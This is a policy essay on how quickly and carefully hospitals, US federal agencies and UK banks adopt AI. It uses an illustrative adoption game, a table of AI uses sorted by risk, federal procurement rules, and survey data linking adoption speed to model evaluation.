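Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about countries by comparing nuclear weapons with nuclear power. Countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations, because accidents at power stations harmed people nearby and turned the public against the technology. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rush to adopt AI haphazardly, but they left military AI out of their analysis. Hegseth's 2026 memorandum on speed is a military example of such a rush.

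The race models differ on who a disaster harms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume it hurts all competitors equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer who skips precautions, which is closer to a hospital's situation. Where harm is local, a careful hospital can keep its own patients safe by declining to buy an AI system, without an agreement with its careless neighbour.

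Institutions can also benefit from AI without being the first to adopt it. The second hospital to buy an AI scribe still gets a scribe, and may hardly mind that another hospital had one first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving enmity, or how much each team minds the other winning, is enough to make both teams take every precaution in the two-team example. In law and scientific research, however, Narayanan and Kapoor say that gains from AI can feed contests that add nothing for society. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file three times as many documents, neither is better placed and the judge has more to read, but a firm that refuses to take part may lose the case.

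Some harm does spread beyond the institution using the AI. Hospitals that buy the same product share its flaws, and a scandal at one may make patients elsewhere refuse the tool. Purchases also help fund the development race that worries Grace, though any one hospital's contribution is tiny.

Her questions apply to institutions adopting AI better than her catastrophe scenario does. In TIME she asks how much safer it is to go slower, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how others will respond. A hospital that buys an AI scribe after its competitors probably loses little. A bank may lose more if faster lenders take its most reliable borrowers. As in her model, safety work can also help competitors, if the careful hospital publishes its tests. But a tool that works for one hospital's patients may fail for another's, so her assumption that competitors get half the benefit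 may be too generous.

### When a good name speeds others up

How others respond matters most when they tend to copy the careful institution. Opinion leaders, in Rogers's sense, influence what their neighbours adopt, so a respected hospital that adopts an unproven tool may give it credibility before anyone knows whether it works. An administrator who has never tested the tool can then justify buying it by pointing to that hospital.

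The Mayo Clinic, one of the world's leading hospitals, is an early adopter that others might cite. An article in Prospect reports that the clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 percent more radiologists since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. A clinic that copied the models without the radiologists would take a much bigger risk. The article does not show that any clinic has done so, and evidence that Mayo had led less careful buyers to adopt AI faster would make this argument much stronger.

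The words people use can also make a technology seem settled. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) treats calling AI "normal" as a rhetorical act as well as a description. Adoption by a famous university could similarly make AI seem settled to a school board. In his keynote, Narayanan instead expects public backlash against AI to grow if AI researchers let it take over much of their own work without setting boundaries.

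Restraint can also spread by imitation. Grace notes that countries with quite different cultures have held back from cloning humans and altering their genes without an explicit agreement, and that China imprisoned someone who edited the genes of babies. Similarly, a hospital's public decision to wait before adopting AI might give smaller hospitals a reason to wait.

A small game shows when early entry by a careful institution helps and when it backfires. Northside, a careful hospital, and Quickcare, a less careful chain of clinics, each decide whether to adopt an AI triage tool this year or wait. The points are invented:

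- If only one of them adopts early, it shapes what local patients and suppliers expect. That is worth 3 points to it and costs the other 3.
- Adopting early costs Northside 1 point, because it has to test in a hurry.
- Quickcare's early adoption harms some patients. Northside counts this as 4 points lost, and Quickcare ignores it.
- Going first without a respected example costs Quickcare 4 points, because insurers and patients are wary. If Northside adopts too, the cost falls to 1.

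Northside's points come first in each cell.

| | Quickcare waits | Quickcare adopts early |
|---|---|---|
| Northside waits | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| Northside adopts early | 2, −3 | −5, −1 |

Quickcare's plans depend on Northside's. If Northside waits, Quickcare does better by waiting too, scoring 0 rather than −1. If Northside adopts early, Quickcare does better by adopting, scoring −1 rather than −3. Northside is therefore choosing between 0 if both wait and −5 if both adopt, and adopting early causes the careless adoption it wanted to get ahead of. An administrator who took Quickcare's plans as fixed would miss this and always adopt early, because that scores Northside 2 points more whatever Quickcare does.

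Now suppose Quickcare has impatient investors and trusting patients, so that it loses 1 point instead of 4 by going first alone. Adopting alone then earns it 2 points, and it adopts regardless of what Northside does. Northside gets −7 if it waits and −5 if it moves early, so it should move early.

Usually Northside will not know which situation it is in. It gains 2 points by adopting early and loses 7 if Quickcare does, so adopting early helps Northside only if it raises the chance of Quickcare's early adoption by less than about 29 percentage points. If that chance would rise from 60 to 80 percent, Northside's average score improves from −4.2 to −3.6, but if it would rise from 20 to 80 percent, the average falls from −1.4 to −3.6.

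Northside's example might also make Quickcare more careful. If Quickcare copied Northside's checks and the harm to patients fell from 4 to 2, the result when both adopt early would be −3. That is much better than −7 if Quickcare was going to adopt anyway, but still worse than 0 if it would have waited. The game leaves out any benefit of the tool to Northside's own patients, because if that benefit justified adopting early, Northside wouldn't need a strategic reason to do so.

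The private companies in Vaintrob's argument are probably more like the impatient Quickcare. They will not wait for a federal agency to adopt AI, so the agency's delay does little to slow them. The case for holding back is stronger with small clinics, schools and town councils that look to a well-known neighbour before buying, because they are more likely to respond to its choice. Nobody has measured how much they respond when the choice is about AI, and a careful institution would need at least a rough guess before holding back to influence them.

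### Whether anyone listens

The main reply to these arguments is that waiting keeps influence only if somebody listens to those who wait. A regulator can refuse a licence, an accreditor can make a test a condition of approval, and a large hospital group can tell a supplier which flaw is holding up its order. But a small hospital that delays a decision without telling anyone why has no effect on the product or on its neighbours.

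Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a government agency loses trust if it adopts AI too quickly, and cite New York City's chatbot, which told businesses to break the law. But they add that if an agency moves too slowly, private companies may take over basic public functions with less accountability. People already ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules because official guidance is hard to follow, and an agency that offers no service of its own has no say in those answers. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, whom they cite, warns that an agency devoted to procedure can perform so badly that it loses the legitimacy the procedure was meant to earn.

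In their 2025 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people adopted the internet gradually, as prices fell and they tried it at work or at a friend's house. New AI tools reach almost everyone at once, so not using them has become more of an active choice. A hospital that has made no decision about AI scribes may find that its doctors are already pasting notes into a chatbot at home. It then has shadow AI, with no control over the recordings and no evaluation of the results.

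The latest paper from this camp is more critical of delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology's effects. But they object when protecting existing arrangements becomes the goal, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They want institutions to reform themselves so that they can use AI well. On their view, the extra time does little good unless institutions do something with it. Where drug trials delay new medicines, for instance, they ask how to make the trials faster as well as safe.

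For a hospital, that could mean publishing what it has tested, what error rate it would accept and what would change its decision. Such a list gives suppliers a standard to meet and smaller hospitals one to copy. It also makes the hospital's restraint visible, which helps others match it, as Fudenberg and Koh found for developers.

A cautious institution can keep its influence and still be wrong. Grace lists vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that kills about 500,000 people a year, among the technologies that safety concerns have held back. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. People continued to die of the disease during the ban, and the agency kept its authority throughout.

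## The case for choosing use by use

The ban on human trials of strep A vaccines also ruled out the small trials that might have shown which vaccines were safe. A blanket decision about AI can be too broad in the same way. A hospital that pauses all AI for two years delays software that writes up budget meetings as well as software that suggests drug doses, and a hospital that orders every department to adopt AI by spring rushes both.

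A third view is that an institution should decide how fast to adopt AI separately for each use, rather than setting one overall speed. It should adopt early where mistakes are small and easy to undo, wait where they are grave, and build expertise in every area, including those where it is waiting. Vaintrob, who makes the fullest case for faster adoption, also holds this view. She notes that no single mechanism controls how fast the US government adopts AI. Blanket acceleration could override critical safety measures for negligible gains, and broad restrictions could block useful and fairly safe work. She prefers to judge each measure by its own costs and benefits, starting with "win-win" measures that make adoption both faster and safer.

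Clear rules are one such measure. A cautious official who cannot tell whether the rules allow a tool will probably not use it, so a plain list of permitted uses can increase adoption. Vaintrob adds that badly fitted rules slow adoption and weaken compliance. She also warns that loud calls for more AI may lead agencies to buy weak tools for show.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies classify each use of AI by the type of risk (misuse, malfunction or systemic harm such as growing dependence on AI), the sensitivity of the sector and whether errors are reversible. Officials would also agree in advance on "if-then" triggers. For example, if a benefits tool wrongly rejects more than a set share of claims, staff stop using it until someone independent has reviewed it. They would repeat the exercise every three or six months,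 looking at incidents, near misses and updates to the model. Xavier wants the scheme to work whether AI progress stalls, continues or speeds up, but has not tested it in any institution.

### Six uses in one hospital

Suppose a hospital is considering AI for six jobs. The ratings below are judgements, and those for outside use are the least certain. "Outside" means other hospitals, insurers, suppliers and patients.

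| Use | Harm from a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Outside use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of staff meetings | Small | Yes, by correcting the notes | Very common | Start now |
| Scheduling | Usually small | Usually, with a phone call | Common | Start now, but staff book urgent referrals |
| Billing codes | Moderate, mostly money | Yes, at a growing cost | Common | Start soon, with coders checking samples |
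| Replies to patient messages | Small to grave | Not once the patient has acted | Growing | Pilot on routine questions |
| Sepsis alerts | Grave | Not if the patient has died | Common | Test with alerts switched off |
| Treatment advice | Grave | Often not | Some doctors use AI in diagnosis | Wait, and test on past cases |

Several of these uses should be split up and judged separately. An error in the notes of a budget meeting does little harm, but nobody can take back a leaked recording of a disciplinary hearing, so the hospital should keep the tool out of those hearings. Scheduling software that double-books patients who often miss appointments would make the poorest patients wait longest. An early pilot for patient messages should include replies about parking but not replies about chest pain.

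If billing software codes every claim slightly too high, the hospital may owe an insurer a large repayment three years later, even though each code looks harmless on its own. A weekly check of 50 claims would catch the problem early.

US federal hospitals, such as those that treat veterans, can start from an official list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The list is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The list includes patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, which cover sepsis alerts and treatment advice. For these uses, a hospital has to test the tool before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train operators, provide human oversight and let affected people appeal. Using AI to write notes of staff meetings would normally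 require none of these steps.

Heavy AI use outside an institution is a reason for it to start learning sooner, but it should not lower the institution's standard for relying on a tool. Otherwise, a careful hospital would end up with the standards of its least careful neighbour. If patients already ask public chatbots about their symptoms or treatment, they get AI advice even if the hospital delays, so its nurses need to know what the chatbots get wrong. Some American doctors already use AI to help with diagnosis, so even a hospital that is waiting to adopt it needs a rule about that use now.

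### Gaining influence before relying on the tool

If the hospital delays using AI for sepsis alerts and treatment advice, it loses influence unless it can gain skill, data or a say over norms another way. Defenders of choosing use by use suggest several ways to do this.

**Small pilots** let staff learn how a tool fails while the old process still runs. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, people who deal with the AI can opt in and out where possible, and the agency still applies the safeguards where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to learn early, but OMB sets no specific time limit. An agency could keep a risky tool in "pilot" for years, and most federal AI uses are at that stage or earlier. A hospital can avoid this by setting an end date and a pass mark before the pilot starts.

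**In-house technical staff** can judge a product that the institution has not adopted. Vaintrob wants agencies to pay skilled people more, hire them faster and encourage existing staff to experiment with low-risk uses. She also suggests that public testers work with AI companies on early-stage models. A tester who finds a flaw before release could improve the product for every later buyer, including those who would never have checked. Skilled staff also need managers who let them experiment. Federal technologists who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings that a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment had mattered a lot.

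**Shared testing** helps because one hospital sees too few cases to measure a tool's catch rate precisely. If a sepsis tool catches 10 of the 30 cases in a hospital's silent trial, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 51 percent. If five such hospitals pool their results and the tool catches 50 of 150 cases, the range narrows to between 26 and 41 percent, which is clear evidence that it misses most cases. The hospitals can take that figure to the supplier together, and they will have had to agree on what miss rate they would accept. Each hospital still has to look at its own results, since the tool may do worse for one group of patients than it does on average.

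**Contract terms** determine who keeps the data and who may check the tool. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to bar suppliers permanently from training commercial products on non-public agency data without explicit consent. An agency can then refuse consent or trade it for a lower price. Contracts must also let the agency monitor the tool regularly, for example every three or six months. When the agency runs its own evaluation, it must use test data that resembles real use as closely as possible and is hidden from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to the test.

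OMB also requires protection against lock-in, such as the right to move data and models to another supplier. It encourages agencies to demand that a supplier restore the previous version if an update performs worse. That matters for a hospital because a scribe that passed its tests in March may be running on a different model in June.

OMB does not apply these terms to common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text, so some AI may arrive in an update without new terms. It has also told agencies to share contract clauses and negotiated prices in an online library, but only the executive branch can use it. A small private hospital would have to bargain alone or find partners.

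Suppliers help write the terms too. In October 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, issued AI contract language ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The version that took effect on 19 October included changes that industry groups had requested during a public comment period (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). People who use no AI can also comment during such periods, so a late adopter can influence norms this way.

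**Reusing approvals** saves an agency time that it can spend on local tests. Vaintrob wants one agency's authorisation to count at another, and a fast track for products that officials have already vetted. This works well for security checks, since the encryption in a scribe is the same in Ohio and Texas, but badly for accuracy, which depends on local patients and accents. Brookings notes that federal approvals also tend to assess a system at a single point in time. A reused approval may therefore be for a version that no longer exists.

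**Prepared teams** are meant for a crisis that forces an agency to adopt AI quickly. Vaintrob proposes experts on standby, standard procedures for rapid adoption, training for officials, and continuous testing of leading products by outside groups. Officials could then choose from tools that had already been tested instead of accepting whatever a supplier offered. She also wants backup systems, and staff who can step in if an automated system fails. A hospital, for example, could have nurses practise every few months watching for sepsis without automated alerts.

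Pilots, staff and contracts contribute more to capability and data than to norms, and it is doubtful how far the capability transfers from one use to another. Practice with meeting notes teaches staff to check generated text but teaches them little about whether a predictive model misses sepsis, so the silent trial is still needed.

### Who can do the sorting?

Sorting uses takes some of the expertise that late adopters lack. An inexperienced manager may class sepsis software as a harmless reminder and never ask how many cases it misses. Even large agencies classify similar tools differently. Brookings found that two offices in the US Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, but only one labeled it high-impact. PATTERN predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been linked to decisions about early release.

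A weaker institution can borrow a list from a stronger one, as a veterans' hospital can borrow OMB's. A borrowed list is much better than none, but it will miss local facts, such as a clinic where nobody reads the AI's draft replies before sending them because only one nurse is on duty. It would probably be better to hire or share one competent evaluator first and then sort the uses. Defenders of early adoption will dislike this because it delays even the easy uses a little.

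AI uses can also become harder to reverse over time. Each small use may be easy to drop in its first month, but after three years a hospital may have AI in its notes, scheduling, billing and messages, and few staff who remember the old procedures. No single approval would have created that dependence. Xavier's regular reviews are meant to catch it, since they cover dependence on suppliers as well as incidents. But the hospital can act on what a review finds only if it has kept people who can still do the work without AI.

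### When the categories loosen

Institutions may also narrow a category once it becomes inconvenient. In 2024, US agencies had to flag AI uses that affected people's rights or safety. In 2025, the Trump administration replaced those labels with "high-impact". Brookings describes this as a change from systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to those that are "the principal basis" for them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years' inventories. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 (85 percent) were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight others gained the label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

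Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were for law enforcement at the Department of Justice. One kind of downgraded tool uses machine learning to rank threats that reach FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason for the downgrade was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision.

By this count, the category is fairly stable, though some uses drop out of it. The count may miss some changes because Brookings could match uses only by agency and name. Agencies flagged 351 uses in 2024, so about 140 had no match, and some of those may have continued under new names. The number of flagged uses rose to 445 in 2025, but they made up a smaller share of a much longer inventory.

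The wording changed less than Brookings's summary suggests. OMB's 2024 memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, already defined rights-impacting AI by whether its output was "a principal basis" for a decision. It applied a broader test, "control or significantly influence", to a list of uses that agencies had to presume were covered. The 2025 memo uses "a principal basis" for both the definition and the list. The change therefore matters most for listed uses, such as a tool that strongly sways parole decisions without being a main basis for them.

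Whether a tool counts as high-impact can also depend on a single word. A decision can have several principal bases, but an office that reads "a principal basis" as "the principal basis" can exempt any tool that staff use alongside something else. Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security applied the label differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked tools as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label and noted that the output was not the sole basis.

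The Biden administration had loosened its own draft as well. The Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024) notes that the draft covered AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" certain outcomes. The final version changed "meaningfully" to "significantly".

Officials can also loosen a category without rewording it. OMB presumes that AI used as a principal basis for federal hiring decisions is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic supplies the justification for the decision. The office says it wanted to help "overly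 cautious" agencies.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clear instructions. But he objected that agencies can now use AI summaries and recommendations about a candidate without the required safeguards, even though these will probably heavily influence the decision. His objection is strong, because an official with 300 applications and one afternoon will probably read little besides the summaries.

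The sepsis example shows another weakness in this reasoning. If a nurse reviews every alert, a hospital could argue that the nurse's judgement is the basis for treatment and the software is not high-impact. But when the tool misses a case, the nurse has no alert to review. OMB's memo recognises the risk from AI that "silently declines to take an action", but a hospital that looks only at who makes the final decision could overlook it. It would be better to sort uses by what happens to the patient if the tool is wrong and nobody notices.

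Publishing how AI uses are classified helps keep institutions honest. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and each decision that a listed use is not high-impact, with the reasons. Brookings could count downgrades only because agencies publish their inventories. A private hospital has no such duty under OMB's rules, so it could reclassify its sepsis tool without anyone outside knowing.

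Officials would also be less tempted to avoid the high-impact label if it added two days of work instead of two months. Anex-Ries and the personnel office both stress that the label does not forbid a tool, and officials avoid it partly because of the work it brings. Vaintrob suggests giving agencies more staff and computing power for safeguards and automating as many of them as possible. Some officials would still avoid the label, because a test can also produce a result they do not want.

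### What it concedes to the other positions

Advocates of choosing use by use accept that an institution that delays every use of AI loses practice, data and bargaining power, and that an agency cannot build expertise in the week it needs it. But they reject a single deadline for all uses. The 30 days in Hegseth's memorandum may be enough to check a note-taking tool, but not a tool that helps choose military targets.

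Supporters of choosing use by use agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI should spread slowly where errors are costly, and that dependence makes a buyer less able to object. They also respond to the worry that a respected hospital's purchase encourages careless purchases elsewhere. If the hospital publishes a list of the uses it accepts and refuses, neighbouring hospitals that want to copy it can see that it uses AI for scheduling but not for treatment advice. It is unknown whether they would copy the refusals as readily as the purchases.

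The case for choosing use by use is weakest where the stakes are grave and outsiders are already moving fast. A hospital that runs sepsis alerts for a year without showing them to clinicians will learn a lot about them, but this gives it influence only if the supplier listens to a customer that has not switched them on. A supplier still competing for the hospital's business probably will, but one that already sells to most hospitals may not. The careful hospital would then need backing from a regulator, an accreditor or enough other hospitals.

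## Are early adopters less careful?

A careful hospital needs allies against its neighbours only if they are less careful, and its delay is useful only if it spends the time on testing. Under premise 4, early adopters are less careful, and under premise 1, careful institutions adopt later because of their care. Researchers can check both premises if they have data on adoption speed and care for the same institutions. The best such data come from American hospitals.

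### American hospitals in 2024

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses a yearly technology survey by the American Hospital Association. The survey goes to every hospital's chief executive, who is asked to have the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems fill it in. Of 4,376 nonfederal general hospitals, 2,253 replied between April and September 2024, and 2,174 of those answered the questions about AI. The paper's percentages give extra weight to the kinds of hospital that replied less often, so that they describe the whole country.

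The figures cover only generative AI built into the electronic patient record. The 31.5 percent of hospitals that already used it were early adopters, and the 24.7 percent that planned to use it within a year were fast followers. The other 43.7 percent were delayed adopters. Most of these had no plans to use it, a few had plans for the next five years, and in 5 percent of hospitals the person answering did not know.

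The measure of care covers only predictive models, an older kind of AI that estimates, for example, a patient's risk of falling. Respondents said how many of these models their hospital had evaluated on its own data, by testing for accuracy, testing for bias, or monitoring after installation. A hospital got credit for a check only if it had applied it to most or all of its models, so a hospital that had tested a third of them counted the same as one that had tested none. The measure doesn't cover whether a hospital tested its generative tools, told patients about its AI, or set limits on it.

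Among 1,302 hospitals that had generative AI (early adopters) or expected it soon (fast followers), those that did all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be early adopters than those that did only one. This estimate adjusts for differences in size, ownership, finances and record system, and its plausible range is 4.5 to 19.6 points.

Hospitals that did none of the checks were also less likely to be early adopters than those that did one. Before adjustment, 28 percent of them already used generative AI, against 61 percent of hospitals that did one check, 55 percent of those that did two and 40 percent of those that did all three. Hospitals that evaluate nothing often have little money or technical staff, which would also slow their purchases.

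The same figures also give the make-up of each group. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the shares work out as follows.

| | No checks on most models | One or two checks | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 23% | 30% | 47% |
| Fast followers | 22% | 14% | 64% |
| Delayed adopters | 55% | 15% | 30% |

Fast followers were the most thorough group, and delayed adopters were by far the least. This comparison leaves out the nearly half of delayed adopters that used no predictive AI and so had nothing to evaluate. If those hospitals are included, the share of delayed adopters with a record of all three checks falls to about one in six.

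Premise 1 therefore fits some fast followers and few of the hospitals further behind. Everson and colleagues suggest that the fast followers were a mixture of hospitals with little experience of evaluating AI and hospitals that wanted stronger evidence before they bought. Delay beyond a year was mostly associated with limited resources. Sixty-nine percent of independent hospitals were delayed adopters, compared with 32 percent of those in multi-hospital systems, as were 60 percent of critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote. Some of these hospitals may have held back out of caution, since the survey did not ask for reasons, but limited resources would be enough to explain why a hospital with 20 beds and one computer technician has no AI.

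The result for premise 4 is mixed. Early adopters were less thorough than fast followers, and almost a quarter of those with predictive AI had no check on most of it. Yet nearly half did everything the survey asked about. Thorough evaluation did not rule out early adoption, since 40.2 percent of hospitals with all three checks already used generative AI, and the same share of them planned to start the following year.

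Non-profit hospitals were also more likely than for-profit hospitals to adopt early, which counts against the idea that commercial operators rush ahead while public-spirited ones hesitate. Among non-profit hospitals, 41.1 percent were early adopters, as were 53.9 percent of major teaching hospitals. Only 6.5 percent of for-profit hospitals were early adopters, while 51.4 percent were fast followers. Large for-profit chains may make one decision for all their hospitals, which would put many of them in the same group.

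There are several reasons to be cautious about the 12.1-point gap. The study shows an association at one point in time, so it cannot show that thorough evaluation caused the delay. Among early adopters and fast followers, the raw gap between hospitals with one check and hospitals with three was about 28 points. More than half of that disappeared after adjusting for other differences, and unmeasured differences might account for more. The hospitals with one check were also a small group, about a tenth of those using predictive AI.

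The scoring may be unfair to early adopters as well. A hospital with four models can evaluate most of them in a few weeks, while one with sixty needs a permanent team. If early adopters have more models, they would score worse for the same effort. Hospitals that took predictive AI from the supplier of their record system were also 22.4 points more likely to be early adopters than fast followers. Some may have started early because their supplier made the models easy to turn on, whatever their attitude to testing.

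### How far behind were the careful hospitals?

Using the 2025 survey, the same three researchers report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) that 77 percent of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI, which they say far exceeded the previous year's projections. But that figure includes tools outside the patient record, which the 2024 figures left out. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61 percent.

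Early adopters and fast followers together made up 56.2 percent of hospitals in 2024, so that share would have had generative AI in the record by 2025 if every fast follower had kept to its plan and no other hospital had adopted it. The actual figure was about five percentage points higher, so adoption slightly exceeded hospitals' plans. Use inside the record almost doubled in a year, which is very fast for hospital software.

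This suggests that most careful hospitals were not behind for long. Nearly two thirds of the fast followers with predictive AI did all three checks, and the 2025 total is about what one would expect if they had adopted on schedule. In that case, they would have been between a few months and two years behind the early adopters. An early adopter that started in spring 2023 would have led a fast follower that started in spring 2025 by two years, but one that started in summer 2024 might have led by only six months.

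The surveys cannot prove this because they do not follow individual hospitals from one year to the next. The 2025 study also does not measure evaluation. In principle, the thorough hospitals in the delayed group could have postponed again while less thorough ones adopted scribes. It is also unknown whether the hospitals that waited used the time to test scribes. Some may have been waiting for the supplier's installation team.

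How much an institution loses by adopting a year later depends on whether an early lead lasts. The hospital in the opening example spent a year checking AI scribes before buying one. According to the surveys, 73 percent of hospitals used AI to document visits by 2025, so if that hospital had begun its checks in 2024, it would have finished at about the time the tool became normal.

Hospitals did not generally cut back on evaluation as they took up more AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares two years of the survey. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63 to 71 percent, and the share that tested for bias rose from 44 to 57 percent. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and in 2024 about one respondent in five did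 not know whether their hospital tested for bias. Still, if everyone were abandoning safeguards to keep up, these shares should have fallen.

Chang and colleagues also found that larger hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems were more likely both to use predictive AI and to evaluate it. This would explain much of the hospital evidence, because a hospital needs money and staff both to buy early and to test properly. Care slows adoption only among institutions with the resources to adopt, where a thorough hospital may take some months longer than an equally rich one that skips some of the testing.

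Some late adopters may be the least careful. In 2025, 12 percent of hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, so they adopted the new tools without any practice in evaluating the older ones. Critical access hospitals, which still lagged on predictive AI, were about as likely as similar larger hospitals to use generative AI. Richwine and colleagues think this may be because scribes and office tools seem less risky and need less well-organised data. A small hospital can therefore buy an AI scribe long before it has anyone who could check its work. Inexperience isn't carelessness, but an invented allergy in a patient's note is equally dangerous in either case.

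### Care and incapacity in US agencies

The US government publishes less about how quickly and how carefully the same agency adopts AI, but its yearly inventories of AI uses provide some evidence on both. For 2025, Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses across 41 agencies, up from 21 agencies in 2023. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses each in 2025, while those with fewer than 1,000 employees reported about five each.

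The totals are rough because agencies report on themselves, and some listed ordinary statistical software as AI while others did not. The Department of Defense does not have to report, and the inventories leave out AI that DOGE, the cost-cutting unit, brought in. Even so, the pattern resembles the one among hospitals, with large organisations well ahead and small ones barely started.

The record looks worst on safeguards, where the paperwork for more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses is incomplete. An agency that left one answer blank counts the same as one that left them all blank. Some agencies may have tested a tool properly without filling in the form, but others described their safeguards as still in progress for systems that staff were already using.

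Even on a generous reading, this fits poorly with premise 1. The government was slow to start many projects and did not fully document the ones it finished. If agencies had been slow because they insisted on finishing their tests, the documents should have been most complete for the finished tools.

Brookings's account of the bottlenecks helps explain how that can happen. Most are shortages. Since 2016 the government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs, and under 3 percent of the listings mentioned AI. Agencies begin planning a budget a year and a half before the financial year starts, so they must guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost. A central fund for modernising technology offers more flexible money, but the applications are long and agencies are generally expected to repay it from later savings or budgets.

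Some delay in adopting AI comes from nervousness. Senior officials may not understand the technology or have time to learn about it, and without their backing even talented staff may fall back on familiar methods. This is caution in the everyday sense, but it doesn't show whether a tool is accurate. Public distrust adds to the delay. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent four years earlier. An agency that holds back for that reason is responding to a real concern, but it isn't testing the tools either.

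Only a small part of the delay looks like care. Before an agency can run a new system, officials assess its security, and cloud services go through a separate federal approval. These steps protect sensitive data, but they don't show whether a tool gives correct answers. The Paperwork Reduction Act can even slow down efforts to check. An agency that wants to survey the public, for example to find out whether its benefits chatbot misleads people, may need advance approval, which can take six to nine months.

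Brookings relied partly on interviews with federal technologists, who may be quicker than privacy lawyers to describe a safeguard as an obstacle. That bias would exaggerate the delay caused by care, yet care still appears to cause much less delay than staffing and funding problems. No one has measured how much delay each causes. This evidence suggests that an agency would gain little speed by dropping its accuracy tests, because those tests are rarely what delays it.

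### Banks that started early

British banks were among the first institutions to adopt AI even though they are closely regulated, so close regulation does not always delay adoption. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* calls finance an early adopter and cites a survey from early 2025 in which 21 percent of finance and real estate firms used AI, compared with 16 percent of firms across the economy.

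The regulators' own surveys give much higher figures because they cover mostly larger firms, which adopt AI sooner. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 75 percent of 118 firms used AI in the survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2024. The regulators published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026, and the figure had risen to 86 percent, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

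Whether these early adopters are careful depends on the kind of care, but they do limit what AI can do on its own. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, reports that 80 percent of firms use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Only 2 percent give those agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one firm in ten expects agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

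These firms are much weaker on testing. Only 24 percent said they understood the systems they buy from outside suppliers in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. In 2024, nearly half of the firms using AI described their understanding of it as partial. A bank in this position has adopted early and kept a person in charge of each trade, but could not say much about why its fraud software blocks one customer and not another. About 100 firms completed the 2026 survey, all reporting on themselves. The survey did not compare them with firms that waited, so it cannot show that a bank adopting later would have tested more.

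Evidence on results comes from the United States and predates generative AI. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) studied 36 large bank holding companies from 2010 to 2018, which held about 82 percent of the industry's assets at the end of that period. They measured investment in AI by the share of employees with AI skills, using a large collection of résumés. They measured harm by operational losses, meaning money lost through fraud, legal trouble, broken systems and similar failures, using confidential reports to the Federal Reserve.

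Banks with more AI staff had higher operational losses relative to their assets. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI staff was associated with losses 24 percent higher, or about $12 million more a quarter for the median bank in the sample. The extra losses came from fraud by outsiders, trouble with clients and products, and system failures. Losses that AI would be unlikely to affect, such as damage to buildings, were not linked to the share of AI staff.

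A bank might hire AI staff because it was already losing money, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, McLemore and Mihov used the fact that some banks had long recruited from universities that turned out to be strong in AI research. When demand for AI staff took off, those banks could hire them more easily, for reasons that had little to do with their losses at the time. The link between AI staff and losses remained. The method assumes that these hiring ties affect losses only through AI, but banks that recruit from those universities may also run more complicated businesses that can fail in more ways.

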